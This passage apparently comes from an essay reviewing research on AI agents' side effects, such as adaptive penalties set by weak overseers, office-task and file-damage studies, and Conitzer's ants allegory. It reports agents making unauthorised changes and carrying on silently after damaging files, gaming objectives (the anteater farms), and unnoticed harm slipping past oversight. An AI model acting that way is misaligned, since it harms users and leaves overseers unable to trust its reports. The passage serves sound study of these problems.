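where the loss is 1 if something went wrong and 0 if nothing did, the target is the rate of failure that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the target is 5 per cent and η is 0.2, each failure raises *b* by 0.19 and each success lowers it by 0.01. It then takes 19 successes to cancel one failure, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in twenty.

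In tests on programming tasks, weak overseers used this method to constrain a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. In text-based games, it greatly reduced unethical choices without reducing the agent's score. The failure rates were close to the targets. But the method works only if each failure is recorded. If an agent crushes something and nobody notices, the system records a success and lowers *b*, so unwitting harm makes the agent less careful next time.

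Much of the other recent work counts side effects rather than penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks and checked for changes the user had not authorised. It found such damage in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions were the most dangerous, but the damage rate was still 8.4 per cent in tasks whose traps involved no ambiguity. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents succeed by interfering with other useful work on the same computer, and describes itself as continuing the earlier research on side effects.

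These tests work because their designers know what was there before the agent acted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging people's files in ordinary use. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about a tenth found out only later. People who never noticed would not have reported it, so the real share of unnoticed damage must be higher.

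### Humans in the service of ants

A different approach is to let the smaller party say what it wants and build the larger one to obey. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether this would work even if obedience were guaranteed. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests as the ants understand them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans.

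In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They do it well and find it satisfying. Then a disease kills many ants, and the humans don't know what to do because they have studied only the jobs that ants can understand. The colonies collapse. The humans are not especially troubled and carry on with their tasks.

The humans in the second memoir are free to act in ways the ants could not foresee, but they want the satisfaction of killing anteaters. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the colonies, and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first, which saddens the humans, but they continue. AI researchers know this kind of failure well, in which an agent told to maximise some measure does so in a way its designers would have hated. Conitzer adds that the designers in this story, the ants, can never find out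 what went wrong, because nobody could explain an anteater farm to them.

One way to prevent such farms would be to let humans study anything but take only actions an ant would recognise. In the fifth memoir, humans living under this rule identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the nest. They are not allowed to make an antifungal drug, because that is too far beyond anything ants understand, and many colonies die.

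In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they knew everything humans know. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after much dispute, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following human ideas about what is good for them.

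Conitzer concludes that none of the arrangements is completely satisfactory. He thinks that giving good instructions to an AI as far above us as we are above ants would require settling some of the hardest problems in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong, though he does not consider the task hopeless. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, one that is faster than people or better at engineering but whose actions people could still at least partly follow.

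Conitzer makes a good case that ants could not direct humans well. But "completely satisfactory" is a high standard, and several of the memoirs describe humans who fail to help rather than humans who do harm. In the first and fifth, the disease would have killed the ants even without humans. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans, and the rule in the fifth memoir is meant to prevent such farms, though he notes that humans under that rule might still steer ants towards anteaters for the pleasure of rescuing them. The smaller party's limited ideas matter less when the aim is only to avoid harm than when it wants a cure.

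A smaller party can also report a harm without understanding its cause. Gulliver could scream without knowing what the reaper planned to do. Scientists who study farm animals rely on this when they let the animals choose. A hen about to lay an egg will push as hard at a heavy door to reach a nest box as she will to reach food after several hours without eating. She doesn't understand the egg industry, but a farmer can still learn something from her choice about how to build a henhouse. However, such evidence covers only things the animal has some experience of, and it may come too late. A larger party that wanted fewer complaints could also silence them instead of dealing with the cause.

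The comparison with ants is weakest where partial understanding is possible. Conitzer suggests that quantum physics may be near the limit of human comprehension, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. Yet people have used it to design lasers and computer chips. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have options that people could not understand even roughly. If people can roughly understand the options, they can make sensible decisions about things they could never do themselves, as patients do when they agree to surgery. But patients depend on the surgeon to describe the risks honestly, and an AI that gave people's interests no weight would have little reason to be honest with them.
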